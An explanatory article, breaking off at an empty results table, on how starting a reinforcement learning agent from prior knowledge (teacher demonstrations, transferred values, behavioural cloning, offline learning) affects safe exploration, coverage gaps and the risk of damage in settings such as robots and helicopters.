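# How starting a reinforcement learning agent from prior knowledge can make it dangerous in risky settings

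## Reinforcement learning, exploration and prior knowledge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by acting and observing the results. Engineers have used it for game-playing programs, robots, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. An agent that starts with no knowledge has to try actions more or less at random. This takes time in a video game, but it can destroy a real helicopter. Engineers therefore often use a person's demonstrations, an existing controller or earlier training to set the agent's behaviour or its estimates before letting it learn from its own actions. This step is called initialization, and the person or controller that supplies the demonstrations is called the teacher.

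Starting a reinforcement learning agent from prior knowledge helps it avoid many early mistakes. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) identifies two weaknesses in this approach, one of which can lead to injury.

### How an agent learns by acting

At each step the agent observes a state (for a helicopter, its position, speed and tilt), chooses an action, and receives the next state together with a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Its initial policy is the one it has when it begins to learn from its own actions. The quantity the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

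$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor γ normally lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward received now.

To choose well, the agent needs to know how much return each action will bring. The Q-value of an action *a* in a state *s* is the expected return from taking *a* there and following the policy π afterwards:

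$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{take } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

The agent does not know these numbers and has to estimate them. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy and corrects them after every step. If the agent took action *a* in state *s*, received reward *r* and landed in state *s′*, the rule is

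$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\Big(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\Big)$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresh one. The fresh estimate, in the large bracket, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action *b* with the highest estimated value in the new state. The step size η is the weight on the fresh estimate, so at η = 1 the fresh estimate replaces the old one.

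Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example. Three cells stand in a column with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. All Q-values begin at 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. In the first episode (one run from start to exit), the agent wanders until it happens to leave by the bottom, and the value of "down" in the lowest cell becomes 1. In the second episode, it passes through the middle cell, where the value of "down" becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The third episode raises the value of "down" in the top cell to 0.81. The value estimates spread backwards from places the agent has been, so it has still learned nothing about the top exit, which it has not tried.

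### Three ways to explore

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would stop learning about the others. So it has to explore, which means trying actions other than the one it currently judges best. Q-learning with a table of values provably reaches the correct values, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The simplest way to explore is epsilon-greedy. The agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. The random choice doesn't depend on how bad an action looks. In Murphy's example, with two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of taking the worse-looking action whether the estimated values are 5.1 and 4.9 or 9 and 1. Over a hundred such steps, it will almost certainly take that action at least once.

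A stochastic policy gives every action a probability, and the agent samples from that distribution. In a Boltzmann policy, the probability rises with the action's estimated value. For the same pairs of estimates, at one particular setting, the worse action has a 45 per cent probability when the two estimates are close and practically zero when they are far apart. This is safer, provided the estimates are right. For an action the agent has never tried, the estimate is either its starting value or an inference from other cases.

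Where actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a throttle setting, the agent can explore by adding a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the action it would otherwise take. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, use this method and call the standard deviation of the noise, σ, the "risk parameter". At σ = 0 the agent repeats its existing behaviour and discovers nothing. As σ grows, the agent finds new behaviour but becomes more likely to reach distant, unfamiliar states and to come to harm. Small noise keeps each action close to the familiar one, though small deviations can add up over many steps.

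### Why an uninformed agent has to be hurt to learn

None of these methods accounts for danger. Suppose the top exit in Murphy's grid were a cliff, with a reward of −100. Before the first episode, the entry for stepping off it is 0, the same as the entry for walking to the goal, and it stays 0 until the agent steps off. García and Fernández note in the survey that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable.

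Estimating risk instead of reward does not avoid this problem. In one method from the survey, the agent has to crash repeatedly to learn the probability of ending in a crash.

A better algorithm will not remove this problem, because it is a problem of logic. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces it to a choice called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action brings high reward forever, the other brings low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen distinguishes them. If the agent tries unknown actions, it may never recover, but if it refuses to try them, it may miss the good one. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this dilemma by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake.

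*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) analyses what happens without that assumption. It considers an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying everything. If the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. The theorem covers agents that can rule out no computable environment in advance, whereas any helicopter controller has to handle a far narrower range, so it does not predict that a given robot will crash. It does show that thorough exploration cannot be counted on to be safe by itself.

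The agent therefore needs outside help or an added assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the options into three groups: assuming that errors are recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, and letting it ask a mentor for help. Initialization belongs to the second group. The safety proofs in that group typically assume that the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic, or that it already has a fully safe policy and someone resets it periodically, but a batch of demonstrations usually supplies much less than this.

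### What "safe" means, and what the agent can know

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximize expected return in problems where it matters to maintain reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both. The requirement may apply during learning, deployment, or both. Much of the later work narrows this broad definition to maximizing reward under an explicit constraint, such as a cap on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also record whether each algorithm's guarantee holds during training or only after learning has converged. A guarantee that holds only after convergence does not protect a helicopter that is still learning in flight. They add that training on a fixed dataset is inherently safe because the agent does not interact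 with its environment while it trains, so the danger of initializing from recorded data arises only when the agent begins to act.

An error state is a state in which damage or injury has occurred, such as a crash, whether to the agent or to something else. A state can be harmless in itself and still lead to an error state. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) formally distinguishes the states that satisfy every constraint now from the smaller set in which the current policy will continue to satisfy them. For example, a car approaching a bend at 120 km/h has not crashed, but whether it will crash depends on what its policy does next.

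Coverage is how far the prior knowledge includes the states and actions that a good policy needs. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures it by dividing how often the best policy meets each pair of state and action by how often the pair appears in the data, then taking the largest ratio. A value of 1 means the data match the best policy's own behaviour. If the data omit a state that the best policy visits, the value is infinite, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that consistent improvement from the data alone is then impossible. An agent that acts for itself can fill the gap by visiting the missing state, but in a risky setting that visit may be dangerous. The measure also leaves out states that the best policy never visits, so flawless driving demonstrations can score close to 1 and contain nothing about how to recover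 from a skid.

An agent's knowledge also depends on how it is stored. A tabular representation keeps a separate entry for each state, or for each state and action, as in Murphy's grid, so changing one entry doesn't affect the others. Function approximation stores the estimates in shared parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, which produce a number for any state. Continuous problems need something like this because no agent can visit and record every position and speed. But an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and the network returns a value even for a state unlike any in its training, with no indication that the value is a guess.

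### The claim of 2015

At the end of section 4.1.1 of their survey, on providing initial knowledge, García and Fernández concede that initialization biases the learning process and that most such methods converge rapidly, properties that "can ensure their applicability to risky domains". But they identify two weaknesses. If the initialization lacks information for "all important states", the agent "may end up with a suboptimal policy". Exploration after the initial training can also take the agent to new states where it "has no information on how to act", so that the probability of damage or injury is "greatly increased". They add that a table is easy to initialize, while a more complex representation may be "very difficult or impossible" to initialize.

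The passage cites no experiment for either weakness and gives no baseline for "greatly increased". The statement is plausible if the comparison is with an agent that stays among familiar states, but it would be odd for an agent that knows nothing, because every state is new to that agent. Elsewhere in the survey, García and Fernández write that initial knowledge mitigates the problems of random exploration but is not sufficient to prevent the undesirable situations that arise later. The fair reading is probably that initial knowledge lowers the danger at first but does not remove it afterwards. It could still leave people worse off than no initial knowledge would, if the agent looks so competent that they run it on hardware they would never have entrusted to an agent that started with none.

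The remark on representation is the weakest part, because "impossible" cannot be true in every case. The same section describes the winning entry in a 2009 helicopter-control competition, which started from neural networks that imitated existing controllers.

### Lost reward and damage

The claim combines two harms that are easy to confuse: a policy can earn less reward than it could, or it can cause an accident, such as crashing the machine. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) separate them mathematically in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. They add up the reward the agent forgoes over all its episodes and try to keep the total small. The agent may perform poorly while it learns, but its expected safety costs must stay within a fixed budget in every episode.

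Suboptimal policies can be safe, and many are safe because they are suboptimal, like that of a driver who never leaves the slow lane. García and Fernández (2014) assume a teacher that gives safe demonstrations but performs far from optimally.

A policy's mistakes cause damage as well as lost reward when they carry the agent into a state from which that policy can no longer avoid an error state. How soon this happens depends on the task. A warehouse robot that takes a poor route arrives late, but a helicopter that responds poorly to a gust may have no chance to recover. Plaut and colleagues point out that superb driving after a car crash does not make up for the crash. A policy with a high expected return may still be dangerous, because a rare catastrophe can have little effect on the average.

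The two harms are also linked through learning. An agent with a safe but mediocre initial policy could keep it and lose some reward without hurting anyone. The usual reason to let it learn further is to recover the reward it loses because of gaps in its starting knowledge. To do that, it has to try actions its teacher never showed it, and these take it into states where it has no information on how to act.

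## Ways to put prior knowledge into an agent before it learns

Before an agent starts to explore, its designers can give it any or all of a policy, a critic and stored data. What the agent still lacks depends on which of these it received. The critic is the part of the agent that estimates values and so guides changes to the policy. The stored data are records of states, actions and rewards from which the agent can keep learning. Early methods tended to supply one of the three, while current robot systems often start with all of them.

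### Learning values while a teacher drives

One way to avoid an ignorant agent's mistakes is to let a teacher act while the agent learns. Smart and Kaelbling found in *Practical Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Spaces* (2000) that their algorithm learned extremely well when they started it with a small amount of data from a person. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2002) describes a two-phase procedure. In the first phase, a simple program or a person with a joystick drives the robot while the agent only watches, applying the Q-learning update to each state, action and reward it observes. This can work even if the driver is poor, because the update uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whatever the driver does next. In the second phase, the agent takes control and chooses actions using the Q-values it has learned.

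Smart and Kaelbling tried this on a wheeled robot that had to reach the end of a corridor. It received a reward of 10 there and 0 everywhere else. A fixed rule set its speed, so it learned only how to turn. After 30 runs under a simple steering program, the learned policy took fewer steps than the best of those runs, so they let it control the robot. Performance fell briefly, probably because the robot was now meeting situations that the predictable steering program had never produced. After 35 runs under its own control, the robot's performance was statistically indistinguishable from the best that one of the two researchers achieved with a joystick.

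When the teacher hands over control, the agent has a partial Q-function, whose estimates are based on evidence along the teacher's routes and on little or none elsewhere. Driessens and Džeroski (2004), in *Integrating Guidance into Relational Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to problems where random search is hopeless. In one, the agent must unstack ten blocks onto the floor in the fewest possible moves. Only one of about 59 million arrangements earns the reward, and an agent one move away from it still has 73 moves to choose from. Without help, their agent never found the reward and learned nothing. One version, which estimates a Q-value by averaging over similar cases in its memory, could learn the task with as few as five demonstrations. After the demonstrations, the agent explored with a Boltzmann policy based on its partial Q-function. Driessens and Džeroski acknowledge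 that this function is neither correct nor complete, but they only needed it to be good enough to lead the agent to more rewards.

### Values from a formula or another task

Designers can also choose the starting values themselves. *Improved reinforcement learning algorithm for mobile robot path planning* (2022) sets a robot's initial Q-table using an artificial potential field, a navigation formula that treats the goal as an attracting force. A formula can give every cell a value, including cells that nobody has visited, but the values are only as good as the designer's understanding of the task. For instance, an attraction towards the goal doesn't account for a stairwell on the way. García and Fernández describe two earlier examples in grid worlds. Maire (2005) derived starting values from a teacher's demonstrations, and Song and colleagues (2012) set suitable Q-values in advance.

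The values can also come from a different task. Taylor and Stone, whose work García and Fernández also summarize, tried two versions in 2007. In one, they recorded an agent's states and actions in a source task and used the recording to train the agent for the new task before it began to act there. In the other, they used a hand-written mapping between the two tasks to translate the source task's Q-function into a starting Q-function for the new task, which the agent had never performed.

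García and Fernández warn of two problems with using transfer in risky settings. Learning the source task may itself be unsafe, and the knowledge may not carry over because the two tasks can differ in nature. Suppose an agent learns to drive a car and a designer transfers its Q-values to a lorry. The lorry also has a steering wheel and brake pedal, but it takes much longer to stop, so a following distance that had a high value in the car may lead to a crash in the lorry. Learning the source task in a simulator avoids the first problem but may worsen the second, since the simulator's physics can differ from the real vehicle's.

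### Evolution from a teacher's network

The helicopter controller that won the 2009 competition started from policies instead of values. Its designers, Martín H. and de Lope, used an evolutionary method, which tests a population of neural networks and makes altered copies of the ones that score well. According to García and Fernández, they put networks that imitated existing controllers, the teachers, into the first population and restricted crossover (combining two networks) and mutation (random changes to the weights), so that each new network differed only slightly from the teachers. Koppejan and Whiteson began from a single network whose weights reproduced a teacher's behaviour. García and Fernández judge Koppejan and Whiteson's algorithm "somewhat ad-hoc" and suited to a specialized set of environments.

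Such an agent starts with one or more complete policies that can already fly. It has no estimate of what would happen if it flew differently, because the method scores whole flights rather than single actions. The agent learns that a mutation causes a crash only by crashing. Its protection therefore comes from keeping the changes small, as it does for an agent that explores with a little Gaussian noise.

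### Copying, offline learning and pretrained robots

Behavioural cloning, now a very common way to start, trains a policy by supervised learning to copy a teacher's actions. The data are *N* pairs of a state *s* and the action *a* that the teacher took there, and training adjusts the policy π to make this quantity small:

$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss falls as the policy gives the teacher's actions higher probability. The loss doesn't include a reward, so engineers can use recordings that nobody has scored. However, the quality of the demonstrations limits the quality of the policy, a limit that Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) call the "imitation ceiling" in *FORCE*. Human demonstrations inevitably contain some poor or inconsistent actions.

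Offline reinforcement learning also trains on a fixed dataset, but it uses recorded rewards to fit a critic as well as a policy. The main difficulty is that the critic may overrate an action missing from the data, and the agent cannot try the action to correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues lower the estimated values of actions the policy proposes, but stop once an estimate reaches the value of the behaviour that produced the data. They then train the policy on a weighted sum of two objectives, copying the demonstrations and choosing actions that the critic rates highly. The agent starts with both a policy and a critic, but its value estimates for actions outside the data are still untested.

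Zhang and colleagues apply this to a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Developers typically pretrain such models by imitation. Zhang and colleagues then continue training in three stages. They first run offline reinforcement learning on expert demonstrations. Next, the robot makes a small batch of trial runs with its current policy, and they retrain on both these runs and the old data, so that the critic is trained on states the robot actually reaches. Finally, the robot learns from live experience without human intervention. Across simulated tasks and real tasks with a robot arm, the method raised success rates by 79 percentage points and beat earlier reinforcement learning methods by 10 per cent.

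*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) calls pretraining followed by reinforcement learning the "predominant approach" to producing reliable policies, in fields from language modelling to robotics. One of its examples is π*0.6, a vision-language-action model that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025. This is a judgement by specialists and not a count, but it fits both 2026 papers, which assume a pretrained policy and study how best to improve it.

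### What a policy leaves out

The methods differ in what the agent has available when it chooses its first action:

| Method | What goes in | What the agent starts with | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a teacher drive | States, actions, rewards | Q-values along the teacher's routes | Tested values elsewhere |
| Values from a formula | The designer's knowledge | A Q-value for every entry | Evidence that the values are right |
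| Transfer | Values or records from a source task | A translated or pretrained Q-function | Whatever is special to the new task |
| Seeded evolution | Copies of teachers' networks | One or more policies | Values for single actions |
| Behavioural cloning | States and actions | A policy | A critic |
| Offline reinforcement learning | States, actions, rewards | A policy and a critic | Tested values for actions outside the data |

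A policy without a critic specifies what the agent should do, but not how bad the alternatives are. For example, suppose a teacher always brakes when approaching a bend in a car. After behavioural cloning, the policy might give braking a probability of 98 per cent, and coasting and accelerating 1 per cent each. If the true Q-values are 10 for braking, 9 for coasting and −100 for accelerating, coasting is slightly worse than braking and accelerating is a disaster. The cloned policy gives coasting and accelerating the same probability because its loss measures only how well it matches the teacher. An agent that samples its actions from this policy has about a 63 per cent chance of accelerating into the bend at least once in a hundred attempts. A Boltzmann policy that used the true values at a typical temperature would explore more but be far safer, because it would coast about a quarter of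 the time and practically never accelerate.

This advantage depends on the critic having learned that accelerating is bad, and good demonstrations may not show that either. Driessens and Džeroski had this problem with a second version of their agent, which stores Q-values in a decision tree. They gave it 500 flawless demonstrations of stacking blocks, and it learned nothing useful while it watched them. Since it had never seen a bad move, it learned which states were near the goal but not which moves were good. When they used a teacher that alternated between optimal and random moves, the agent did learn from the demonstrations. The version that averages over similar cases did not have this problem because its measure of similarity takes the action into account.

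In their Tetris experiments, the teacher was a set of simple rules that cleared an average of 6.3 lines per game. An agent that received demonstrations at intervals throughout training learned to clear more than 12. An agent that received the same amount of guidance all at the start did no better than one that received none.

Dong and colleagues found a similar weakness in neural-network critics. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, they started two agents from the same cloned policy, giving one a critic pretrained on the demonstrations and the other a critic with random weights. The pretrained critic improved success rates little or not at all, and on several tasks it made learning worse. Where it sped up early learning, the lead disappeared as training went on.

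They offer two explanations. A critic trained on the old policy's data estimates the return from continuing to follow that policy, whereas the agent needs to know what will pay under the better policy it is moving towards. The two sets of values differed even when the starting policy already succeeded almost every time. The other explanation concerns the narrowness of the data. A single policy tends to choose nearly the same action whenever it meets a given state, so the critic has little basis for comparing actions. Its estimates collapse towards

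$$Q(s,a) \approx V(s) \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where *V*(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* when the agent follows its usual policy. Such a critic can recognize a promising situation but can barely tell one action from another.

To make the data more varied, Dong and colleagues train several policies on the same demonstrations, let each one attempt the task, and give the agent the records of all these attempts. Performance was on average 26 per cent better than with ordinary critic pretraining. But between 10 and 30 per cent of the added attempts were failures. A failed attempt does no damage in a simulator, but on a real machine it might break something. A critic needs examples of bad actions before it can warn of danger, so someone or something has to take those actions first. Imperfect demonstrations may supply some of the variety with less risk. Smart and Kaelbling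 drove their robot by hand "quite sloppily", and the agent learned faster from this than it had from the consistent steering program.

Dong and colleagues measured success rates, not damage, so their results do not show that a critic with random weights is just as safe. Their algorithm also limits how far the agent can depart from the cloned policy. It samples eight actions from that policy, makes a small edit to each, and takes the original or edited action that the critic rates highest. While the critic is untrained, its choice is close to arbitrary, so the agent's good behaviour depends on the cloned policy and the limit on edits.

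Stored data influence every later update rather than the agent's first action. Dong and colleagues draw half of each training batch from the original demonstrations and half from live experience. Zhang and colleagues sample equally from two stores, one holding all live attempts and the other holding expert data and the robot's own successes. Both methods are meant to preserve competent behaviour while the agent learns from new attempts, whereas an agent given only a cloned policy has no stored demonstrations to keep learning from.

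### How much early harm it prevents

The best figures show how long an agent without prior knowledge can spend acting at random. Smart and Kaelbling simulated a robot that chose its turns at random in a corridor 10 metres long. At best, it took slightly over two hours to reach the end for the first time, and until then it had no reward to learn from. The real robot, which started from demonstrations, completed all its training in about two hours. Smart and Kaelbling concede that a less naive search would narrow the gap. However, an agent without knowledge of the task has little on which to base such a search.

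The evidence on collisions is weaker. García and Fernández report that the starting values used by Maire and by Song and colleagues "drastically" reduced how often an agent hit obstacles, but they give no numbers, and hitting an obstacle in a grid world damages nothing. They also infer that the winning helicopter controller must have crashed less, because each crash carried a large penalty and the winner had the highest total reward. That inference is reasonable, but the competition scored performance after the learning phase, so the result does not show how many helicopters an agent would have wrecked while learning.

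Early accidents should still be less common, because the agent's ignorance cannot cause a collision while a teacher drives, and the agent already has some idea of where to go when it takes over. How much this protects it depends on the task. A corridor's walls keep a robot roughly on course, but Smart and Kaelbling also set their robot to reach a target in open space while avoiding an obstacle, and there an almost perfect policy could just miss the target and never recover. They counted how many of ten test runs succeeded. Driving past the target and hitting the obstacle both counted as failures, although only the collision can damage the robot.

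## When the starting knowledge leaves out important states

García and Fernández warned that an agent may end up with a suboptimal policy if its initialization does not include information about all the important states. The agent keeps learning after initialization and could in principle fill the gap, but often it does not, because its current policy determines which data it collects, and it learns its next policy from those data.

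### How a gap keeps itself open

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal by two routes. Its teacher always drove the first, and the robot has correctly learned from those demonstrations that this route has a value of 5. The second is a short cut with a true value of 10, but nobody drove it, so its entry in the robot's table still holds the starting value of 0. A greedy robot always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so at the junction it takes the familiar route. It updates only the estimate for the action it took, which leaves the short cut at 0, and so it makes the same choice on every run. After 10,000 runs, it still has no evidence about the short cut and has collected 50,000 units less reward than it could have.

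The robot would have corrected an overestimate. If the starting estimate had been 20, the robot would have tried the short cut, received 10 and lowered the estimate. But an underestimate can last forever, because the robot avoids the actions that would show it is wrong.

Random exploration breaks the loop if the better route is close. With four actions and ε = 0.1, an epsilon-greedy robot takes any particular unfavoured action with probability 0.1 / 4 = 0.025, so it would find a short cut that began and ended with a single unfamiliar turn after about 40 runs. Now suppose the short cut needs five unfamiliar actions in a row, and at each of them the robot's estimates favour turning back. Its chance of getting through is

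$$0.025^5 \approx 0.0000000098,$$

or about once in 100 million attempts. At one attempt a minute, that takes nearly 200 years. Shorter excursions don't help. A robot that goes two steps in and turns back arrives late, and correctly concludes that the detour was worth less than 5.

One success is also not enough. The basic Q-learning update moves value back one step at a time, as in Murphy's grid, so the first success raises only the estimate for the last of the five actions. The robot must then take the first four by chance, which happens about once in 2.6 million attempts, then the first three, and so on until the higher value reaches the junction. Q-learning is still guaranteed to find the correct values, but the guarantee assumes infinitely many attempts, so it doesn't help in practice.

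Many gaps in the starting knowledge close as the agent learns. Smart and Kaelbling's corridor robot soon took fewer steps than its teacher, probably because even slightly better steering was rewarded. A gap tends to last when the better behaviour is several steps away and the steps leading to it bring no reward.

### Measuring the gap

The coverage ratio introduced earlier has a standard name, single-policy concentrability, and a standard symbol, C\*. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Finetuning*, use it to work out how much a good initial policy can speed up learning. They call that policy the reference policy, μ. Let $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that an agent following policy π is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *h* of a run. Then

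$$C^{*} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi^{*}}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)},$$

where π\* is a best policy and 0/0 counts as 0. In words, C\* is the largest factor by which the reference policy under-represents anything the best policy does. If the best policy brakes at a certain bend in 80 per cent of runs and the reference policy does so in 20 per cent, C\* is at least 4. The name contains "single-policy" because the reference policy has to cover only one best policy and not every policy the agent might try.

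For the delivery robot, the teacher's driving gives an infinite C\*, because the best policy always takes the short cut and the teacher never does. Adding the random exploration described above makes C\* finite but still about 100 million, so a finite value guarantees very little by itself.

### What a partly covering policy is worth

Xie and colleagues give the agent a lot of freedom. It may run any policy it likes, and it can look up what the reference policy would do in any state. Its task is to find a policy whose expected return falls short of the best by at most Δ, in as few episodes as possible. Let there be *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps in an episode. Leaving out constants and logarithms, two simple strategies need the following numbers of episodes:

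- running the reference policy over and over and applying offline reinforcement learning to the records takes about $H^3 S C^{*}/\Delta^2$, provided Δ is small
- ignoring the reference policy and exploring from scratch takes about $H^3 S A/\Delta^2$.

One would expect a clever mixture to beat both. Xie and colleagues prove that in the worst case none does. Whatever the agent's method, there is a problem on which it needs at least on the order of

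$$\frac{H^3 S \,\min\{C^{*}, A\}}{\Delta^2}$$

episodes. With ten actions and C\* = 2, a good reference policy can cut the work to a fifth. If C\* is above 10, the agent might as well have started from nothing.

The proof uses a problem that resembles many separate slot machines, each with *A* levers. The best lever on each machine is always among the first *K*, where *K* is the smaller of C\* and *A*. The reference policy pulls one of those *K* at random. The agent learns from this policy which levers to skip, but not which of the *K* is best, so it still has to try them all.

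This is a worst-case result, and a real task may be easier. The theorem also assumes that C\* is finite, which fails when the reference policy leaves out something essential. The offline strategy then has no guarantee, and the agent has to explore from scratch. Exploring from scratch is much faster in these proofs than it was for the delivery robot, because the algorithms do not rely on a lucky run of random actions. They are optimistic, meaning that they treat anything unfamiliar as excellent until the data show otherwise. They therefore send the agent into unfamiliar states on purpose, which is efficient in a simulator but dangerous in a real helicopter.

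Partial coverage is worth more when the gap comes late in the task. Xie and colleagues also study a reference policy that covers the best policy well up to step *h*\* and may be useless afterwards. Their hybrid algorithm follows the reference policy up to that step, explores from there, and then uses offline learning to improve the early part. It needs about

$$\frac{H^2 h^{*} S C + (H-h^{*})^3 S A C^2}{\Delta^2}$$

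episodes, where *C* is the concentrability of the covered part. Take 100 steps, ten actions and *C* = 2. If the reference policy fails only in the last ten steps, the formula gives about 1.8 million × *S*/Δ², against 10 million × *S*/Δ² for exploring from scratch. If it fails in the last fifty, the figure rises to 6 million. The saving comes from having a competent policy carry the agent to the edge of what it knows, so that nearly all the exploring happens on the far side.

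Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Xie and colleagues count every run of the reference policy as an episode, but Wagenmaker and Pacchiano count only interaction beyond the existing data, which is closer to the situation of a company with years of logs. By this measure, combining old data with new exploration is provably better than using either alone. Their algorithm directs its exploration toward the relevant regions that the old data do not cover.

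They also distinguish finding a good policy from knowing that it is good. An offline algorithm can return a nearly optimal policy without being able to verify that it is one, and verification requires broader coverage than finding the policy does. Similarly, the delivery robot's records are consistent with the familiar route being the best, but they would be the same if the short cut were worth 10 or ended in a stairwell.

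*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent can explore efficiently if there exists a data distribution that covers every policy it might follow, even if the agent does not know that distribution. It is not enough for data covering a single best policy to exist, because such data exist for every problem (the best policy would generate them), including problems that are too hard to explore efficiently.

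### When the exploration policy is fixed in advance

Optimistic algorithms keep changing their policy as data come in. In a risky setting, people may want to approve each exploratory policy before it runs, but they can't approve thousands of them. In *Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data*, Zhang and Zanette (2023) therefore ask how much an agent can learn from one exploration policy chosen beforehand.

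Zhang and Zanette's algorithm counts how often each transition (a state, an action and the state that followed) appears in the old data. It treats transitions above a threshold as known and builds a model of the environment from them, replacing every other transition with a move to a dead end that gives no reward. It then practises exploring inside this model to produce a single policy, which the agent runs in the real environment for *K* episodes. The dead ends keep the exploration within the region that the agent can already navigate. Zhang and Zanette write that this prevents the agent from getting "trapped" in unknown regions, though they are concerned with wasted exploration, not physical damage.

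Compared with any other policy π, the final policy falls short by at most about

$$\frac{H S \sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{H^4 S}{N}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where *N* is the number of old transitions and μ(*s*,*a*) is how often each pair of state and action occurs in the distribution they came from. The left-hand term shrinks towards zero as the agent gathers new experience. The right-hand term does not contain *K*, so it remains "even in the limit of infinite online data". If the old data come from a distribution that never includes something the best policy needs, the sum is infinite, and the algorithm can promise only to approach the best policy within the known region.

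This is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it does not prove that every fixed exploration policy leaves such an error. But the rule that keeps the agent out of unknown states also prevents it from learning that some of them are good.

### Actions that a cloned policy never takes

So far the teacher has never visited the missing region. Behavioural cloning can also lose things that the teacher does do. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, start from the simplest case, a table. If the demonstrations contain *T*(*s*) visits to a state and the teacher took action *a* on *T*(*s*,*a*) of them, the cloned policy is

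$$\pi_{\text{BC}}(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a)}{T(s)},$$

with all actions equally likely in a state that never appears. An action that the teacher did not happen to take gets a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the teacher makes a certain useful move on 5 per cent of visits and the data contain 20 visits. The chance that the move never appears is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, and in that case the clone will never make it.

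Without reward information, no other method can in general do much better than the clone from the same demonstrations. But the clone is hard to improve with reinforcement learning, because most fine-tuning methods run the pretrained policy and adjust it based on the results, and those runs never include the missing move. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a teacher and a pair of environments for which, if there are too few demonstrations, at least half of all possible datasets produce a clone so limited that no policy using only the actions it still takes is as good as the teacher's. After any number of runs of the clone, the expected loss against the best policy is still at least 0.5 in one of the two environments, where the reward for a single step is at most 1.

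The theorem shows only that this can happen. In its construction, the result no longer applies with only 50 demonstrations when the goal is to come within 0.001 of the teacher's return. Neural-network policies also rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero. In practice, the problem is more often that a useful action is so improbable that the agent would need an impractical number of runs to try it.

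Mixing in some random actions can expose the agent to the missing action, but Wagenmaker and colleagues show that this is inefficient. The noise also disturbs states where the clone already acts correctly, so keeping the clone's performance requires very little noise, and even less as the dataset grows. With so little noise, the agent needs a large number of runs to try the missing action.

Their remedy is to add randomness only where the demonstrations leave doubt about the teacher's behaviour. Instead of copying the observed frequencies, they average over all the policies the teacher might have had, weighting each by how well it fits the data. In a table with *A* actions, this gives

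$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A},$$

which amounts to adding one imaginary observation of each action. Take a state with four possible actions in which the teacher always braked. After four visits, the formula gives braking a probability of 62.5 per cent and each of the others 12.5 per cent. After 996 visits, braking has 99.7 per cent and each of the others 0.1 per cent. The final policy mixes a small share of this into the ordinary clone. It keeps the clone's performance guarantee, and to see one of the teacher's rarer actions it needs only about *A* + *H* times as many samples as the teacher would. No method with the same guarantee can do much better than *A* times.

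Counting doesn't work for real robots because their states and actions are continuous. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train a group of networks on randomly resampled versions of the demonstrations and measure how much the networks' predictions disagree in each state. They then train the policy to copy the teacher's actions with noise added in proportion to that disagreement.

They tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks from two benchmarks, Libero and Robomimic. In the main comparison, the robot first did up to 2,000 trial runs, and a critic learned from the successes and failures. Then, at each step, the robot sampled several actions and took the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Uniform noise" means cloning with the same amount of noise in every state.

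| Tasks | Stage | Ordinary cloning | Uniform noise | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
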